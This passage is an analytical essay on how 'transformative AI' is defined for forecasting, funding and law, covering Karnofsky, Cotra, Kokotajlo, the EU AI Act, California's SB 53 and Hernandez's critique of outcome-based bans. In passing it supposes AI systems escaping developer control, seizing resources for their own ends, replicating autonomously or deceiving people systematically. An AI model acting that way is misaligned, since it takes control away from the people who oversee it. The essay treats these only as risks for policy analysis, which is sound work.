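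This answers the point about growth, but it doesn't make the definition precise. Growth did accelerate between the critic's two periods, and that acceleration looks like part of a single break only when viewed over thousands of years. A forecaster would still need to specify the time scale, the measures and the size of the break in advance. Cotra's tenfold acceleration does this for one measure.

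Karnofsky conceded that the term was "quite vague" and not something he could just hand to superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. But he thought it pointed at something important, and he hadn't seen a better way to do that. The critic replied that it was odd to estimate the year something would arrive using a concept unsuitable for superforecasters. Prediction markets need a rule for deciding who gets paid. In *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), a post by the economist Tyler Cowen, Karnofsky hoped that such markets could help estimate how fast computing gets cheaper, but expected markets on transformative AI itself to be harder.

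A funder can act on a vague forecast. If Karnofsky's 10% was roughly right about an enormous change, Open Philanthropy had reason to prepare without knowing which year historians would assign to it. But the critic is right that nobody can score such a forecast. Forecasters therefore can't build a track record, and two people who both say "50% by 2060" may be predicting different things.

Ord met the same objection in 2026. His threshold was AI capable of causing dramatic changes to civilisation, such as making half of all people permanently unemployable or doubling the pace of technological progress. A respondent objected that these examples were each vague and might happen at quite different times. Ord agreed, but replied that precise targets have drawbacks too. A forecast of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs would depend on the last few jobs, some of which people might reserve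 for humans for legal or personal reasons. It also wouldn't establish how that date related to the deadline he cared about, the point by which people must have made advanced AI safe.

The word "precipitates" in Karnofsky's definition causes another difficulty, which a forecasting researcher illustrated with two imaginary systems. Suppose the AI of 2025 would transform the world in ten years if progress stopped there, while the AI of 2026 would do it in one. The 2026 system precipitates the transition because it gets there first, but the 2025 system could have done so too. If the 2025 system counts as transformative, then some people already believe transformative AI exists, because they think current systems would eventually transform the world. If it doesn't, a system's status depends on which systems come after it. In either case, the status depends on the state of the world as well as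 on the system, so two identical models in different countries could differ in status because only one country had built power stations.

### The dispute over GDP

Cotra's growth rate is the most precise of the impact-based targets, but it has drawn objections. The critic of Karnofsky's 2021 post imagined a world economy that grows by only 1% a year for 150 years, ending at less than five times its present size. During that time AI could still change a civilisation's values and fix them in place, and a definition that required fast growth would exclude this.

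Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, objected that growth might accelerate too late to be a useful forecasting target. He argued that forecasters should look instead for a "point of no return", the day when people trying to reduce AI risks lose most of their ability to do so. This could come before output accelerates, for example if an AI system gained decisive influence while most businesses were still working as usual. The loss of control would show up in GDP only later, if at all.

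Kokotajlo's target is better than a growth rate for deciding when to act, but worse for forecasting. People may lose influence gradually, so there may be no single day when it happens, and if there is one, they might not notice that it had passed. To predict that day, a forecaster must first predict narrower events, such as when AI could break out of human control, and then judge how those would affect the chances of recovery.

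A question on the forecasting site Metaculus uses energy consumption instead of economic output. Forecasters predict the first year in which world energy consumption exceeds 130% of every earlier year's. If AI seized resources for its own ends, GDP might collapse, but energy use would probably still rise. The measure therefore covers this kind of catastrophe, and anyone can look up the figure. It doesn't capture a point of no return that comes before energy use surges.

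### Technical knowledge and views of history

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, doubt that technical experts are the right people to predict transformation. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "sceptics". They say the camps disagree on three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether technological progress will accelerate, stay steady or stall. They argue that nobody can settle these questions scientifically, so people rely on their view of history instead.

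Two of their examples show how badly historical curves can mislead. In the early twentieth century the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. A century later Theodore Modis, a leading sceptic who thinks growth naturally levels off, predicted from early data that internet use would stabilise at around 72%, but in the United States it has passed 90%.

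Other evidence supports their argument. In the 2018 survey, people at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than people at two more general AI conferences. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also observes that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. But researchers' median forecasts have moved sharply earlier as AI has improved, and a view of history can't explain a shift of thirteen years between one survey and the next. Technical evidence seems to matter a lot for predicting what AI will be able to do.

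Fisher and Severini's case is stronger for the step from ability to impact, which forecasters have to predict if they define transformative AI by its impact. Vinding describes one view in which human thinking is the main bottleneck to progress, so machines that out-think people will set off explosive growth. In the other view, progress depends on a web of tools, energy and manufacturing in which thinking is only one constraint, so even AI that surpasses every human cognitive ability would leave growth much as it is. Vinding favours the second view because human brains have changed little in 20,000 years, while tools and culture have changed enormously. Supporters of the first view can reply that the supply of minds never grew in that time the way software can.

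The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* takes a position close to Vinding's. It argues that AI can be "transformative" in the way the internet was, but that there are many obstacles to accelerating growth. This amounts to a forecast that transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense is unlikely.

### What economists and forecasters use now

Economists have taken up the term. Trammell and Korinek (2023) use it in the title of *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, and in 2025 Korinek, Erik Brynjolfsson and Ajay Agrawal set out a research agenda for the economics of transformative AI. *Introduction to "The Economics of Transformative AI"* opens with the prospect of perhaps the most consequential economic change "since the Industrial Revolution", which could be a smaller change than that revolution. It then discusses the prediction that AI will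 match or exceed human cognition in virtually all domains, which concerns capability rather than impact. This suits economists, who can take the capability as given and study its effects on wages, growth and inequality. If the definition included the impact, they would be assuming much of what they want to find out.

The Forecasting Research Institute has kept closer to Karnofsky's original idea. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which published its first results in November 2025, asks experts to compare AI's impact with that of past technologies, though this is still a matter of judgement. Experts can choose a more modest precedent than the industrial revolution, so a forecast of something on the scale of electricity can be distinguished from a forecast of something much larger.

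The AI Futures Project mostly forecasts capability milestones. It estimates when AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers and when AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks. People will argue about whether a system has reached either milestone, but they can test it without waiting for a decade of economic statistics. The effects on society need a separate forecast.

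## Does defining AI by its impact help governance?

In governance, a definition can help funders, researchers and officials know what to prepare for, and it can determine whom a law binds and when. Karnofsky proposed "transformative AI" for the first purpose, to help a funder choose causes, and several organisations have since built programmes around the term. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have mostly chosen other definitions for the second purpose.

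### Setting the agenda

The political scientist Allan Dafoe helped bring the term "transformative AI" into academic research with *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, which he published at the University of Oxford in 2018. He defined it more loosely than Karnofsky did. This suited a research agenda because researchers could study arms races, surveillance or mass unemployment without first agreeing on what kind of machine would cause them.

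*Components of strategic clarity*, a later overview of long-term AI governance, treats Dafoe's agenda as a starting point for the field but uses a stricter working definition. The definition requires extreme and practically irreversible effects on society's long-term course, such as disruption on the scale of the industrial revolution "and/or potential existential risk". Including existential risk widens the concept, since an AI system that killed everyone would count even if it had never raised economic output.

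In 2019 Baobao Zhang and Dafoe published *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, a survey of 2,000 American adults. They used transformative AI to explain why public opinion mattered, but they asked respondents to forecast HLMI, which they defined as machines able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each. The median respondent gave this a 54% chance by 2028. Zhang and Dafoe presumably chose HLMI because the public could picture machines doing tasks more easily than a new industrial revolution.

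Coefficient Giving, the successor to Open Philanthropy, calls its AI programme *Navigating Transformative AI*. The programme's page reports more than 570 grants for technical safety research, governance and training for newcomers to the field. Muehlhauser, who wrote the 2019 clarification of the term, is one of the programme's two managing directors. The page doesn't define transformative AI. It focuses mainly on capability, citing a "strong possibility" that AI will soon outperform people in nearly all cognitive domains, and adds that AI could be the most important technological development in history.

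Coefficient Giving also uses the term outside its work on catastrophes. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a $10–30 million call for proposals on global health "in an era of transformative AI". The call funds research and policy work to help people in low- and middle-income countries benefit from advances in AI, but not the development of new AI tools for particular health outcomes. An impact-based term fits this purpose well, since applicants have to think more about a changed world than about the details of the system that changed it.

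A smaller funder, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000 and concentrates on global catastrophic risks. For now, the fund will support work on biological and nuclear risks only where they overlap with AI, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. The term "transformative AI" therefore covers both this programme on catastrophic risks and another on health in poor countries.

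Among AI developers, Anthropic has adopted the term most prominently. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how it wants its models to behave, Anthropic says its mission is to ensure that the world "safely makes the transition through transformative AI". *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) quotes an earlier wording, "ensure transformative AI helps people and society". In its equivalent statement, OpenAI promises that AGI will benefit all of humanity.

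Anthropic does not use the term "transformative AI" everywhere. According to the *2026 Public Benefit Report*, its charter commits the company to developing "advanced AI" responsibly. When Anthropic filed to go public, the mission statement on its website said only that AI "will have a vast impact on the world" (Anthropic, 2026). The differences may mean little, since none of these documents depends on a precise definition.

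Government documents from 2025 and 2026 mostly refer to "frontier" or "general-purpose" AI rather than "transformative" AI. The *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition appeared in February 2026, is about general-purpose AI. The White House's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 promises an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once", which goes beyond Karnofsky's comparison to the industrial revolution. But the plan uses the term "frontier" for the models that the government should test for national security risks.

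### Where the term stands among its rivals

Matthijs Maas's review of AI terms, written for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), helps explain this change of vocabulary. Maas distinguishes three reasons for defining AI: to build it, to study its effects and to regulate it. He then sorts existing terms by what they describe.

| What the term describes | Examples | Maas's view of its use in regulation |
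|---|---|---|
| The form of the AI | AGI, superintelligence, foundation model | Familiar, but often contested and hard to measure; terms for existing systems work better |
| The route to building it | Frontier model defined by computing power, whole-brain emulation | Lets a law target one technique, but may fail when the field changes |
| Its effect on society | Transformative AI, RTAI, OpenAI's definition of AGI by economically valuable work | Good for studying consequences, but hard to apply in advance |
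| Critical capabilities | HLMI, PASTA, frontier model defined by dangerous capabilities | Most promising, though many of the terms need more work |

LawAI says impact-based terms keep attention on society as a whole and encourage comparison with real historical cases. The main drawback is that people may not be able to identify a transformative system until after it has spread through the economy, which makes the term "reactive". Historical analogies can also mislead. PASTA, Karnofsky's stand-in for transformative AI, appears in the last row of the table because it describes what a system can do for science. A regulator who liked Karnofsky's concept would probably have to start from PASTA.

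Maas takes his criteria for a legal definition partly from the legal scholar Jonas Schuett. Such a definition should cover neither too much nor too little, and be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Another suggested criterion is that developers can tell before releasing a model, and ideally before building it, whether the law will apply. The term "transformative AI" does badly on precision, and even worse on letting developers know in advance whether the law will cover their model.

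Courts would add a further difficulty because, as LawAI points out, judges in many countries interpret statutory terms by their ordinary meaning, which may differ from the experts' meaning. When the White House says that AI is already transforming American life, a judge might reasonably decide that a law on "transformative AI" covers software in everyday use.

The term also covers any sufficiently large change, whether good or bad. AI that ended most disease and AI that ended most human life would both be transformative. A funder may want to prepare for either, but a legislator writing a ban or a licensing rule needs to distinguish between them.

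### Can a law wait for the outcome?

The lawyer Katalina Hernandez argues against outcome-based rules in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* (September 2025). She criticizes proposals, common among campaigners, to ban AI companies from developing anything that could lead to human extinction. Hernandez argues that a rule that defines what it prohibits only by the final outcome cannot take effect until that outcome has happened, and extinction would leave nobody to enforce it. She concludes that the law must prohibit the earlier conditions that make the outcome possible.

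Other laws already do this. Under European data protection law, a regulator can fine a company for inadequate security even if nobody has broken in. American export controls make it an offence to supply restricted software without a licence, whatever the supplier intended. Hernandez's main model is nuclear arms control, which limits explosive tests, defines "significant quantities" as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and sets a threshold for missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. For AI, she suggests looking for thresholds in abilities such as replicating autonomously, acquiring resources at scale or deceiving people systematically, though she offers these only as illustrations.

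Hernandez wants exact thresholds because she expects companies to exploit anything vague. She compares this to tax avoidance, in which multinationals comply with the letter of the law but evade perhaps 80% of its purpose. She thinks a society can survive that with taxes but not with an AI ban.

Her nuclear examples support her argument less clearly than she suggests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons without defining what a nuclear weapon is. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the 8 kg and 25 kg figures in its inspection system to judge how much missing material would matter. The missile figures belong to a voluntary export-control arrangement. Arms control therefore relies on both a broad prohibition and exact measures for checking compliance.

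Nuclear negotiators also had the advantage that scientists can calculate the minimum amount of fissile material a bomb needs. One commenter on Hernandez's essay observed that nobody knows the equivalent of this critical mass for AGI. Another reader, replying to a second copy of *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, still proposed exact red lines, which would ban training any model with more than a trillion parameters, more than 10²⁵ computing operations, or an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. GPT-4 scored slightly above 86% in 2023. The reader admitted that the lines might be far too strict, or far too lenient if algorithms improved enough.

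Another reply was that Hernandez had confused a campaign's goal with the text of a statute. The commenter cited the US assault weapons ban, which people promoted under that short name even though the law listed particular models and features. Hernandez accepted that campaigners could talk about extinction, but objected that they still have only the slogan when a legislator asks for specifics. Her position seems right, and it leaves a useful role for impact-based language as a statement of purpose.

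The same example also shows a risk in her own approach, since exact criteria can miss the danger as easily as vague ones. Another commenter thought the assault weapons ban had mostly regulated how guns looked, while more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. A commenter working in Tokyo said that Japan's tax authority instead deliberately leaves some rules ambiguous and punishes companies that exploit loopholes in bad faith. Hernandez doubted that this would work in Europe, or against companies that could move their riskiest projects abroad.

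Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define transformative AI by its *potential* impact, which avoids the problem of timing because a regulator could in principle classify a model as transformative before anyone used it. The proposals that Hernandez criticises also use the word "could", so her claim that they can't take effect in time is too strong. But potential impact is hard to prove. The regulator would have to show that a system could transform society, the developer would bring experts who disagreed, and a court would have to choose between forecasts that nobody can yet check. A developer deciding whether to start a training run still wouldn't know if the law applied.

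### What the laws measure

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It defines that risk partly by impact, including reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception.

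The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. One criterion it must consider is the model's reach, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access. This criterion measures something that happens in society and that officials can count. Reach is much less than transformation, but its use in the Act shows that a law can include an impact-based criterion if legislators choose an early and observable kind of impact.

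Hernandez also criticizes the Act's list of banned practices, more harshly than the text warrants. She writes that these bans take effect only after a company has deployed a system and the harm has become measurable. But the ban on manipulative techniques covers those "reasonably likely" to cause significant harm, and it forbids putting a system that uses them on the market. She is right that a company could still build one internally.

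California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines "catastrophic risk" by impact, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve something on the law's list, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model's escape from its developer's control.

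A developer can find out in advance whether SB 53 applies to it by checking its computing records and accounts. The law's definition of harm affects what large developers must look for, because they have to publish how they assess whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The definition covers only harm from a single incident, which leaves out most of what Karnofsky meant by transformation. If AI put half the workforce out of a job over ten years, the job losses would not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

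Computing power is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. A more efficient method could produce a dangerous model below the threshold, and a harmless model could exceed it. LawAI gives examples of such proxies diverging from a law's purpose. In the 1990s, American export controls on "high-performance computers" applied above a fixed speed, which officials had to revise six times in a decade as ordinary computers got faster. The Outer Space Treaty banned weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", so the Soviet Union developed a system that could carry them through space without completing an orbit. The EU and California have at least planned for revision, since the European Commission can amend the EU's threshold and a California agency must review the state's definitions every year from 2027.

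The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, comes closest to Hernandez's recommendation. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw both superintelligent AI and systems with any of the "precursor" traits it lists, so it could apply before a superintelligence appears. In November an article in the magazine *Reason* objected that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. Some supporters of a ban would accept that result. One of Hernandez's commenters argued for starting with a definition that is deliberately too broad and narrowing it as scientists learn where the danger lies.

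### Capability, deployment and transformation

Dafoe, whose agenda had helped to spread an impact-based definition, later worked with Morris and other Google DeepMind researchers on "Levels of AGI", one of the best-known arguments for judging AI by its capabilities. Its levels depend on how well a system performs compared with skilled adults and how wide a range of tasks it can handle. A "Competent AGI", for example, performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks.

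Researchers can apply the framework in a laboratory, without waiting for employers or courts, because it is based on a system's potential and not its deployment. "Potential" here means what a system could do if someone gave it the task, which is much easier to establish than Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's potential to change society. Morris and colleagues still expect the two kinds of potential to be connected, and write that Competent AGI "may precipitate rapid societal change". A Google follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), argues that poor measurement of capabilities makes it harder for policymakers to design effective rules.

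The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject AGI as a milestone for policy, arguing in their 2025 essay *AGI Is Not a Milestone* that no level of capability will bring sudden economic effects, because businesses need years to build products and change how they work. A company's announcement that it had built AGI would therefore not call for any particular government action. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published the same year, they accept that AI may be transformative in the way electricity was, but they consider electricity a normal technology.

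Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for economic policy. It applies less well to misuse, since someone planning an attack needs access to only one capable system. They would put most of the defence outside the model, for example by making software more secure and institutions more resilient. That is sensible whatever one thinks of AGI, but we still need to know when models become able to help an attacker.

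*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by the American research organisation RAND, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. Citing Narayanan and Kapoor among others, RAND notes that factory electrification took two to four decades to raise productivity across manufacturing. It also warns against assuming the same delay for AI, because software spreads quickly and capable systems might help with their own deployment.

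RAND defines AGI by capability, as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The choice of definition can affect policy advice as well as forecasts. In exercises RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

Different policies should then respond to different stages. RAND ties safety and security measures to capability, since a dangerous ability can matter before many people have access to it. It agrees with Karnofsky that systems short of AGI may be dangerous, and gives hacking, biological research and persuasion as examples. Karnofsky's response was to use a broader term, while RAND points to the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which require stronger precautions when a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities. RAND regards computing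 power as a crude supplementary measure that developers could game.

In RAND's view, governments can wait for evidence of economic change before adjusting labour and education policy. Some existing rules already work this way. In the United States, for example, extra weeks of unemployment benefit become available when a state's unemployment rate passes a set level. A trigger based on outcomes works there because the harm builds up gradually and the government can compensate people afterwards. It would work less well if AI displaced workers faster than schools and training programmes could adapt, and it offers no protection against practically irreversible changes, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call transformative.
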